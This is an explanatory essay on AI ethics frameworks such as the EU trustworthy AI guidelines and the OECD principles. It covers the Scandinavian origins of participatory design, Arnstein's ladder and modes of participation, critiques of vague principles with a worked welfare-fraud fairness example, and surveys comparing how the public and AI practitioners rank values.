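# Participatory design of AI and the place of community values in responsible, trustworthy and ethical AI

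## What are responsible, trustworthy and ethical AI, and what is participatory design?

Responsible AI, trustworthy AI and ethical AI are overlapping labels for artificial intelligence that meets stated social and moral expectations. Companies, governments and international bodies define these labels in published documents ("frameworks"), most of which are essentially short lists of principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability.

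Participatory design began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian trade unions and computer scientists tried to give workers a say over the computers their employers were installing. Its central idea is that the people who will have to live with a technology should help design it. Researchers have since applied this idea to AI. Participatory AI covers any arrangement through which affected people can influence the design, evaluation or oversight of an AI system. Affected people are those whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program is affected, even though only the employer uses the program.

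Work on responsible, trustworthy and ethical AI developed mostly separately from participatory design. People who write frameworks tend to start by describing a good system, while participatory designers start with who gets to decide what a good system is.

### Where the three labels came from

Of the three terms, "ethical" has the longest history. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history written for a British research programme, traces it to "computer ethics", a term the philosopher Walter Maner coined in 1978. For decades the subject was a specialism of philosophers and a few professional societies, and the computing industry took little notice. AI became commercially useful in the 2010s, and controversies followed over its use in recruiting, facial recognition and criminal sentencing. The number of academic articles with both AI and ethics in the title rose from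 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020.

The term "responsible AI" appeared in 2017 as a name for research programmes at AI companies and large consulting firms, which wanted their products to meet society's expectations on fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture all wrote internal documents under that name. Microsoft's principles are typical: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

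A large literature on AI ethics already existed by then, so the firms presumably had some reason to prefer the word "responsible". Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" is a term of praise that leaves open what it requires, whereas "ethics" raises questions about justice and the good life that a company may not want to ask. Responsibility can also mean something less demanding, following the right process with the right checklist, which engineers can do without help from philosophers or political theorists. No company has confirmed this inference about motives, but it fits what the firms went on to do. Tollon and Vallor cite a 2021 count by the researcher Paul de Laat, who found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete step to put them into practice.

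"Trustworthy" came from Brussels. In 2018 a group of independent experts drafted guidelines for the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, took in more than 500 comments through an open consultation, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

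- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and resilient, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, learn its limits, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
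- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people, and its makers involve relevant stakeholders throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and its makers take the environment and other living things into account.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design process, and people can obtain redress.

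The fifth requirement covers participation in half a sentence. The experts did not specify who counts as a relevant stakeholder or how much say stakeholders gain by being involved. In July 2020, after a trial with volunteers, the experts turned the seven requirements into a checklist for developers to assess their own systems.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, followed within weeks. Its members adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019, and the leaders of the G20 economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from it that June, as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. The OECD has five principles that it calls values-based:

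- economic growth that leaves nobody out, together with sustainability and people's well-being;
- respect for human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Member governments revised the text in 2024 to account for generative AI, placing more emphasis on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. Forty-seven jurisdictions now adhere to it.

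The lists of principles published under the three labels are nearly interchangeable, and officials and companies mix the labels freely. The OECD, for example, uses the phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The labels differ mostly in who uses them. Firms favour "responsible", European officials favour "trustworthy", and academics favour "ethical".

### Trust is one thing and trustworthiness another

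Trustworthiness, the idea behind the European label, is easily confused with trust. Trust is an attitude, which philosophers usually describe as reliance plus something more, such as a belief in the other party's good will or commitment. Trustworthiness is a property of whatever people trust, namely that it merits their reliance.

People can trust an AI system that isn't trustworthy and distrust one that is. A patient may trust a symptom checker that is often wrong because it has a reassuring tone and a hospital's logo. She may also distrust a well-tested one because her family had a bad experience with an earlier one. A company can increase trust through advertising alone, but to increase trustworthiness it has to change the system or the institution that runs it.

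Tollon and Vallor report a worry among scholars that the phrase "trustworthy AI" blurs the two, partly by treating software as though it were a person with intentions. The Commission added to the confusion in 2019 by promoting its framework as a way of boosting trust. The news report *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes its vice-president, Andrus Ansip, as saying that ethical AI "can become a competitive advantage for Europe". This matters for participation because involving affected people can make a system deserve more trust, since they know things that its designers do not, but it can also simply make them feel better about a system that nobody has changed. An organisation that measures success by surveys of trust cannot tell which of these it has achieved.

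### The retreat, and the new round of pledges

In an early sign of strain, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (the technology behind today's chatbots). Executives said the paper fell short of internal standards, but Gebru and her co-authors said its conclusions made the company uncomfortable.

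The larger change came in 2022 with the arrival of commercial tools built on such models. According to Tollon and Vallor, competition for the new market weakened the business case for caution. Google DeepMind, Meta, Twitter/X and Microsoft disbanded responsible AI teams. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The following week, at the Paris AI Action Summit, the American and British governments refused to sign a statement calling for AI to be, among other things, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, whose mission no longer covers unfair bias.

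Since mid-2025, the vocabulary of responsible AI has recovered more than the commitments behind it. On 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*), the OECD published guidance to help companies find and address the harm that their AI might do. Civil-society groups had lobbied over the text for two years. OECD Watch's *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* called the result disappointing, though still useful, because it failed to identify the many human and environmental risks. In July 2026, Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* covered an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

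In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight. The administration has since set deadlines, the first on 31 December 2026, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one.

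On 4 December 2026, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on what the signatories call responsible development, at Buckingham Palace. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the King convened leading figures from the AI sector in September, and the text was developed in confidential discussions afterwards. By contrast, the European experts had at least published a draft and invited comment in December 2018.

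### Values, preferences, principles and requirements

All of these documents are about values in some sense, but they use that word and three related ones loosely. To see how the four differ, suppose a clinic's booking software predicts which patients will miss their appointments and double-books their slots.

A value is something people consider important and use to judge whether a system or decision is good. Patients at the clinic might value equal respect, and so believe that nobody should get worse treatment for being poor. A preference is narrower because it is one person's choice among the available options, such as a morning appointment over an afternoon one. Preferences change when the options change, and people can use their values to criticise their own preferences. For example, someone may want the shortest possible wait but think it would be wrong to get it by making a sicker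 person wait longer.

A principle is a general statement that an organisation commits to, such as "our systems treat all patients fairly". A requirement is a condition that the software must meet and that someone can check, such as "patients from the poorest district wait no longer, on average, than patients from anywhere else".

Now suppose that people who depend on buses miss more appointments. The software learns the pattern and double-books them, so when they do turn up, they wait. The clinic's manager can say with a straight face that the principle holds, since the predictions are equally accurate for every district. The patients can reply that sitting for an hour because of where one lives is exactly the disrespect they had in mind. Both sides accept the principle. They disagree about which requirement it implies, and no amount of staring at the word "fairly" will settle that. Somebody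 has to choose, and value-sensitive design, a method for identifying the values of users and other affected people and building them into a technology, is one attempt to make such choices openly. (By this vocabulary most of the EU's seven "requirements" are really principles. An engineer cannot test for "unfair bias" until someone has decided which differences are unfair.)

The clinic's patients are also a community, meaning here a group that shares a place, an identity, a practice or exposure to the same system. Community values are the values its members hold or work out together, including those they disagree about. For example, some patients may well prefer the double-booking because it gets them seen sooner.

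### How participatory design began

Participatory design in Norway started from this kind of disagreement. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with researchers on the computer systems that employers were bringing into its members' plants. The researchers worked directly with the union's local clubs, whose members examined the planned systems, worked out how these would affect their jobs and decided what to demand. The project helped unions negotiate agreements with employers on new technology. Scandinavian researchers called this the collective resource approach, in which the union could draw on their expertise much as management could draw on its consultants and suppliers.

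The approach assumed that some conflicts in an organisation are fundamental and cannot be resolved through better analysis and communication. The Swedish researchers Pelle Ehn and Åke Sandberg argued this in 1979, when management theorists often pictured a company as basically harmonious and so treated disputes over new systems as misunderstandings. For example, a production-planning system that lets managers set the pace of work takes that decision away from the machinist. Even if both understand the system perfectly, they will want different things from it.

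If that is right, a neutral designer cannot find the solution that suits everyone, because there may not be one. The designer can instead help the weaker side argue and bargain more effectively. Critics can fairly object that many design problems are misunderstandings, and that treating each one as a struggle wastes goodwill. The Scandinavians did not deny that clarity helps, but they argued that an organiser who assumes harmony will end up serving whoever already holds the power to decide.

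Bargaining had let unions respond to systems that vendors had already designed, when there was often little left to change. In the 1980s, researchers and Nordic graphic workers in the UTOPIA project tried to design an alternative, computer tools that would keep newspaper page layout a skilled craft. Few typographers could judge a technical specification, so the project built mock-ups on which they could act out a day's work and find problems. Such hands-on methods are the project's main legacy, and designers still use later versions of them in workshops.

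Gro Bjerknes and Tone Bratteteig led the parallel Florence project, which was set in a hospital rather than a factory. They worked with nurses on computer systems for daily care. Most of the nurses were women, and doctors and administrators had more authority than they did. The project drew attention to gender in a movement that had grown up among metalworkers and printers.

As participatory design spread, parts of it became less radical. North American practitioners counted managers and executives among the participants and often worked only on individual features, whereas the Scandinavians had wanted to redesign the whole system and the jobs around it. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish participatory design from two related methods. In user-centred design, designers consult end users about their needs and test ideas on them. In co-design,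 designers and others create a product together, but usually without the political aim of challenging who holds power.

Nobody can list everyone who will be affected by a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, because it is built for many uses and populations at once. Most of those people also have no union. The founders of participatory design did not face these problems. The metalworkers' union knew who would work with a given machine, and those workers already had an organisation, elected representatives and the ability to strike.

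### Arnstein's ladder and the four modes of participation

"Participation" can mean anything from filling in a form to running the project. The best-known scale for it comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on federal urban programmes in the United States, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Its eight rungs are arranged by how much power citizens have over the outcome.

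On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials involve people only to win them over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein did not count this as participation. On the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, citizens hear about the plan, give their opinions and perhaps get a few seats on a committee, but have no assurance that anything will change. She called these tokenism. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power over decisions.

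Delgado and colleagues drew on Arnstein and several other traditions, including deliberative democracy and the mathematics of voting, to describe four modes of participation in AI. The examples of the first two modes below use the clinic's software, a made-up case.

| Mode | What affected people do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences among options that experts wrote in advance | Patients rank three rules for double-booking in an online poll |
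| Include | Discuss and weigh the options, still within limits that others set | Patients spend two days with doctors and engineers debating the same three rules |
| Collaborate | Help to create the candidate designs | Researchers interviewed participants about social robots, brainstormed designs with them and checked the final ideas with the community |
| Own | Shape the procedure and decide the outcome | African language-technology researchers, and queer AI researchers, formed collectives to design and evaluate systems for their own communities |

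Of the first two modes, only deliberation gives people a chance to learn. They can hear evidence, listen to one another and change their minds, whereas a ranking records what they think on the day. Neither mode lets a patient propose scrapping double-booking altogether. Under collaboration she could propose a fourth rule, but the clinic would still decide whether to adopt it. Under ownership, the participants make that decision. They also control the process, including what the question is, who takes part and how the group reaches its answer.

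Delgado and colleagues link ownership to citizen control on Arnstein's ladder, but they offer their modes as a description and do not hold that every project should aim for ownership. A project may reasonably aim for less, because ownership takes time that many people would rather spend on something else, and a quick poll may be enough for choosing the wording of a reminder. Unlike Arnstein's ladder, the scheme has no category for manipulation. A poll whose results are ignored and a poll that changes the software would both count as consultation, so the mode alone is little help in judging good faith.

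For that reason, Delgado and colleagues pair the modes with four questions to ask of any project: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved, and what form their involvement takes. Most of the published AI projects they examined sit towards the consulting end. The second question is probably the most useful, because a project can use different modes for different decisions. The clinic's patients might own the complaints procedure and collaborate on the reminder messages without anyone asking them whether the clinic should predict missed appointments at all.

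## Why do questions of values fit badly into these frameworks?

Critics make four different complaints about the frameworks, often without distinguishing them. They object that the word "trustworthy" applies to people, not software, that people agree on the frameworks only because they are vague, that the principles conflict as soon as anyone applies them, and that turning a value into a number leaves out much of what people cared about. A framework could answer some of these complaints but not others. For example, a conscientious developer might define every term precisely but never ask whether anyone wants the product.

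### Can software be trustworthy?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. When they came out in April 2019, he attacked them in a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would simply make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. The guidelines were a compromise he was not proud of, but he still thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

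Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to the difference between trust and mere reliance. To adapt an example from *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a rope that snaps may badly hurt the climber relying on it, but it does not betray her the way a partner would by letting go of it to answer the phone. Mark Ryan, one of four critics whose arguments Freiman presents, argues that AI can have neither the goodwill nor the moral commitment that philosophers usually require of a trusted party. On another account, trusting someone just means calculating that they will probably perform as expected. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance and would rather people spoke of "reliable AI".

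The wording matters in practice. Freiman worries that people who treat a system as a moral agent will hold it responsible for harm, and so stop scrutinising whoever designed, bought and maintained it.

Some philosophers defend calling AI trustworthy by widening the idea of trust. Braun, Bleher and Hummel, whom Freiman also discusses, point out that people trust non-humans such as guide dogs, prostheses and institutions. Simion and Kelp argue that an artefact's function gives it obligations. *Honesty and Its Limits* reports this view but doubts that a tool can have obligations of the relevant kind. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to uphold commitments set in advance, such as keeping accuracy above 90%. An engineer could test for that, but somebody has to set the commitments, and software that reliably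 picked out tenants for a landlord to evict might meet all of them.

When people talk about trusting a technology, they mostly mean the people and institutions behind it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) applies this to AI. It argues that members of the public cannot assess every system they meet, so they trust regulators and similar institutions, rather than the firms that make AI, to have working ways to catch the bad ones. On this account, when people see firms' AI as untrustworthy, regulation has failed.

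The EU's experts had partly anticipated this reply, since their guidelines ask for trustworthiness in all the people and processes around a system as well as in the system itself. Metzinger's objection therefore applies more to the label than to the guidelines. The reply is less accurate as a description of what people actually do. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) supports it, reporting that trust in an AI system depends at least partly on how trustworthy the organisation behind it seems. But according to *Conditional Values* (2026), some people may welcome AI precisely because they think existing institutions are corrupt, biased or ineffective and imagine that a machine would be less so. For example, a claimant whom officials have treated badly might well prefer to deal with a computer.

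If institutions have to earn trust, it matters who they are and how they treat people, but AI ethics guidelines offer little on either point. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed roughly 100 guidelines and found that most treat trust as a means of realising AI's benefits, and as something that the organisation seeking it can create. They largely leave out the person doing the trusting, who is uncertain, exposed to harm and able to refuse. They also rarely mention who developed or financed a system, or what the working conditions were.

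### Agreement through vagueness

The guidelines in Reinhardt's survey connect trustworthiness with transparency, safety, privacy and human rights, but also with economic growth and women's economic empowerment. They don't share a single principle that makes AI trustworthy. Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthy" is turning into an umbrella term for everything people consider good, and that the guidelines rarely discuss how those goods conflict. For example, the same records can't be both fully transparent and fully private.

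"Responsible AI" is no clearer. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 systematic reviews of the subject and found that five never explained what they meant by the term. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two of the main conferences on AI and society, describes trustworthiness as a contested concept.

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* that this vagueness, which most critics treat as a failure, made the EU guidelines politically possible. They use discourse analysis, a close reading of how the wording of a text favours some groups over others, and borrow the idea of an "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different demands can unite behind it. For example, investors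 in green technology and activists who want a smaller economy can both support "sustainability" as long as nobody makes them define it.

On this account, "trustworthy AI" served the same purpose in Brussels. The guidelines use three adjectives that appeal to different groups, "lawful" to lawyers, "ethical" to ethicists and "robust" to the industry's engineers, so all of them could sign. But Laclau also held that the members of such a coalition are never equals, because one of them supplies the working definition. Stamboliev and Christiaens think industry did so here, and they give three kinds of evidence.

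- Ethics comes after innovation. The experts present trustworthiness as a competitive advantage for European firms and expect ethicists to deal with the effects of systems that industry has already decided to develop. Stamboliev and Christiaens compare this role to a fire extinguisher.
- The main discussion of tensions covers conflicts between one ethical principle and another, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm, but not conflicts between ethics and profit. The text takes for granted that there will be more AI, so the question of whether to pursue a project at all never comes up.
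- The self-assessment is voluntary, and its checklist asks whether "you" have assessed "your data sets", which makes sense only if the reader runs the company. The departments it names include management, human resources and quality assurance.

The evidence about the checklist is the most convincing, because anyone can check whom it addresses. The argument as a whole rests on one document, as Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge, and a close reading cannot establish who won which argument during the drafting. The argument also treats ethicists and industry as separate groups. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, a critical account of the drafting, suggests that the division was less clear. It reports that two academics threatened to withdraw if certain concerns stayed in the text, and that only a hint about long-term risks remained, in a footnote.

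If vagueness was holding the coalition together, its members should have started to disagree once the words had legal consequences. Evers (2024), in *Talking Past Each Other?*, looked for this disagreement in texts that the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published between 2017 and June 2023. The three used much the same language while the rules were voluntary, but split after the Commission moved towards a binding AI Act. All of them wanted regulation in proportion to risk. However, the Commission favoured a single law covering every sector and prescribing how developers handle their data, while the companies wanted separate rules for each sector and targets that they could meet in their own way.

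This is better evidence than a reading of a single text, although it covers only two companies and cannot prove that the prospect of a law caused the split. It also gives some support to defenders of the guidelines, because the Commission had always regarded voluntary guidance as preparation for binding law, while Google and Microsoft thought it was enough on its own.

### Principles that agree on paper

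In the best-known count of principles, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

Jobin and colleagues interpreted these figures more cautiously than the many people who cite them as evidence of a global consensus. The researchers found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to carry them out. Under "justice", some documents called for removing bias from data, some for a right to appeal, and others for fair access to AI's benefits or attention to its effect on jobs. The recommendations could also conflict. For example, reducing bias often requires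 larger and more varied data sets, while protecting privacy may require letting people withhold their data.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines, focusing more on what they left out. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18, and accountability in 17. Only two covered the hidden resources AI depends on, such as energy and the labour of people who label data, two covered cultural differences in what counts as ethical design, and two explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. Hagendorff noticed that the most frequent topics were those for which engineers had already found technical fixes or could expect to find them.

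The two surveys show that people can agree on a list of headings and still disagree about nearly everything under them. Their counts have limits, though, because a single mention of fairness can be meaningless, Hagendorff's sample leaned towards Western texts in English, and both surveys predate today's chatbots.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why this should worry people who hope that the details will sort themselves out. The principles of AI ethics closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have had real influence on doctors. He argues that medicine could use them because of four things that AI development lacks:

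- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers owe their main duty to their employers' shareholders.
- Over centuries, and partly in response to scandals, the profession has worked out detailed norms for what a good doctor does.
- Ethics committees, professional boards and accumulated cases turn general principles into practical rules.
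- A negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a lawsuit. Software engineers mostly need no licence, so they have none to lose.

Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on words such as "fairness" and "dignity" does not justify the rules drawn from them. Philosophers call these essentially contested concepts because reasonable people interpret them differently depending on their political and moral beliefs. Getting from such a word to a rule for a particular product takes several choices, and each needs its own defence. A company can't claim that its method of ranking job applicants has broad support just because everyone supports fairness.

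Hospitals face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to it, and that nothing comparable yet governed AI as a whole. This part of the comparison is now dated because the EU has since passed its AI Act. The logical point still holds, because a legislator who writes "fair" into a statute has to decide what it requires.

### Fairness in a benefits system

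Suppose a city pays income support to 10,000 people and wants software to flag claims that probably contain an overpayment, so that investigators know whom to visit. Real cities, including Amsterdam, have tried to use software on welfare claims.

Claimants who want fair treatment might mean a form that someone whose hours change every week can fill in correctly, an assurance that payments will continue during an investigation, or simply officials who no longer treat them as suspects. The city adopts the principle "Our system treats all claimants fairly." Every claimant can agree with that, but a data team reading it would not learn about the form or the payments.

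The team needs something it can test, so it defines fairness as the absence of bias between groups. This choice is reasonable and common. Evers found that the Commission, Google and Microsoft all narrowed fairness to bias that engineers could fix. But this definition leaves out the confusing form and the stopped payments.

Next the team has to decide which groups to compare. It will probably start with sex and nationality, which are in the database. Nobody has recorded whose hours are irregular, so the team will make that comparison only if a claimant or a caseworker thinks to suggest it. Say that one does, and the results look like this:

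| | Steady hours | Irregular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims with an overpayment | 400 | 400 |
| Claims that the software flags | 600 | 600 |
| Flagged claims with an overpayment | 300 (50% of flagged claims) | 300 (50% of flagged claims) |
| Correct claims that the software flags | 300 of 7,600 (3.9%) | 300 of 1,600 (18.8%) |

The city's manager can correctly point out that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, since half of the flagged claims in each contain an overpayment. The software also catches three quarters of the overpayments in each group. But it is also true that, among people who have done nothing wrong, those with irregular hours have nearly a one in five chance of being investigated, compared with one in twenty-five for those with steady hours.

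Better software could shrink this gap but could not close it without eliminating false alarms. Let *d* be the share of overpayments that the software catches, *p* the share of flagged claims that really contain one, and *r* the number of incorrect claims in a group divided by the number of correct ones. The false alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims that the software flags, is then *d* × *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. If *d* and *p* are equal for both groups, their false alarm rates differ whenever *r* does, unless there are no false alarms. Here *r* is 1/19 for people with steady hours and 1/4 for people with irregular hours, so the false alarm rate for people with irregular hours is 4.75 times the rate for people with steady hours.

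The city could equalise the false alarms instead. It would then have to miss more overpayments to people with irregular hours, or investigate more people with steady hours who were not overpaid. Statistical training does not qualify anyone to decide who should bear which errors.

Even the right metric would count every false alarm the same, whether the claimant gets a phone call or goes six weeks without money. It would also miss people who receive less than they are due, because the software checks only for overpayments. The percentage reported to the city council wouldn't show who chose the groups or the measure.

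The fairness metrics also compare only different versions of the software, so they cannot show whether the city should build it at all. For example, people with irregular hours may make more mistakes because the form asks for a monthly income, and theirs varies. If so, the city might do better to spend the money on a new form instead.

Measuring is still useful. Without the table, people with irregular hours could only have suspected that the city was picking on them, and the manager could have denied it. The harm comes when officials take a good score as a reason to end the discussion.

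### What shared lists are good for

Shared headings such as privacy and accountability let auditors compare firms and give engineers something to cite when they object to a product. With them, a regulator who supervises hundreds of companies does not have to begin each inspection by asking what a good society looks like. Mittelstadt accepts that lists of principles help focus public debate, and that a vague principle can at best leave room for people to specify it differently in different settings, which a precise one would prevent.

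Lists of principles can also protect minorities from local majorities. In the benefits example, people with steady hours outnumber people with irregular hours by four to one. If the city held a vote on the false alarms, the majority could choose, reasonably from its own point of view, to leave them where they are. A principle of non-discrimination that applies everywhere gives the minority a protection that a local vote cannot remove. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks community values should replace the frameworks.

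However, the protection that a list of principles offers depends on who wrote it. Most of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed came from rich countries, and more than a third came from the United States and Britain. No African or South American country had issued its own. A list that protects minorities within a country may still impose the priorities of a few countries on the rest. Jobin and colleagues wanted governments to harmonise their principles without erasing moral and cultural differences, and thought this would require a way to deliberate across regions.

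The remaining defence of these frameworks is that people can fill in the details later, as doctors did. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, was paternalistic and dealt only with professional conduct. Respect for patients' autonomy came much later, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study prompted American reforms in the 1970s. The EU also followed its voluntary AI guidelines with a law, the AI Act. But Stamboliev and Christiaens cite Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who found that the guidelines' unresolved tensions carried over into the Act, including how to agree on standards for judging risk.

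Until someone settles such questions, developers define the contested words as they see fit. Mittelstadt does not assume that participatory or value-sensitive design would solve this, since neither can guarantee that the finished product reflects the participants' values. Researchers had mostly tried these methods in universities, and a company in a hurry may decide that they take too much time or money.

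## Do affected people rank values differently from the people who build AI?

Affected people do rank values differently from the people who build AI, but the differences are mostly modest and not always in the direction that critics of the industry would expect. Given the same list of values, members of the public and AI practitioners mostly choose the same ones. They disagree more sharply about some specific practices, and the people most exposed to a system can differ from both its builders and the general public.

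### What each group puts first

The standard comparison is *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), which predates today's chatbots. Its survey covered a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. Excluding anyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

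Respondents saw 12 values, each with a short definition. Most came from Jobin and colleagues' review of ethics guidelines, but the researchers added performance, meaning useful, accurate and quick results. Respondents first picked the five values that mattered most for AI in general. They then rated values in particular settings, such as a bank that screens loan applicants, and finally chose which of two conflicting values should take priority.

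In the representative sample, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) shows that the top fives of practitioners and the public still shared safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. The remaining value was performance for the public and fairness for practitioners.

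Practitioners rated most values lower than the public did when asked about specific settings. After controlling for the setting and the respondents' backgrounds, the gap on a 100-point scale was about 10 points for accountability, 9 for transparency, 8 for privacy, and 6 for safety and for fairness. There was no clear gap for performance or autonomy. Practitioners chose fairness from the list more often than the public did but rated it slightly lower in specific settings, which suggests that the two tasks measure different things.

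The setting affected ratings more than the respondent's group did. Respondents rated fairness and accountability 18 points lower for a film recommender than for the bank. All the recorded factors, including setting, group, gender, race and politics, explained only 7 to 15% of the variation in ratings. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals in the same group, which a comparison of builders with the public would miss.

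All three groups preferred safety to autonomy and privacy to performance. They disagreed most when fairness conflicted with performance. The public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for setting and background.

Part of the gap reflects who becomes a practitioner, or who answers a survey. About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues attribute about 27% of the difference over fairness to this political difference. Women and black respondents tended to rate values higher, and there were fewer of both among the practitioners. However, 156 of the 175 practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, and practitioners recruited another way might have had different politics.

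Respondents who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance. This is a reason to doubt that people's values can be inferred from their experiences.

### How the question changes the answer

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems. Each system had four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in AI ethics guidelines. Performance, which the American public had ranked second, is not among the 11, so nobody could favour a system for working well.

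Each person made 11 choices about a system for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. In this method, called a discrete choice experiment, researchers infer how much people value each feature from their choices instead of asking them to rate it. People valued privacy most, followed by fairness and transparency, and valued sustainability and solidarity least.

The average preferences were weak. If two systems differ only in that one offers principle A and the other principle B, the chance that someone chooses the first under the researchers' basic model is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are the weights of the two principles. Privacy had a weight of 0.226 and solidarity a weight of 0, so people would choose privacy over solidarity about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference.

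However, this average combined people who cared a great deal with people who hardly cared at all. Carroll and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups according to their choices:

| Group | Share of respondents | Strongest preference | Chance of choosing it over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness | 64% |
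| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |

The researchers suggest that the disengaged group trusts institutions to oversee AI. These people may also have been bored and clicked at random, which would produce much the same pattern.

Rankings also differed by country. Chinese respondents gave privacy about a third of the weight it received across the whole sample and ranked fairness and transparency highest, while Australians gave privacy more weight than respondents from any other country. The Chinese respondents were recruited through a different platform, which may explain some of the difference. As in the American survey, the weights depended on the setting, with avoiding harm counting for more in medicine and fairness for more in lending. The experiment found no single ranking shared by all users. It included no practitioners, so it cannot show how far builders' rankings differ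 from those of users.

Gaps can be much wider when the question concerns something that AI companies do. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on publicly available material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Most people in both groups said no, but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. The public was also more likely to consider AI's present effect on society negative (83%, compared with 46% of practitioners).

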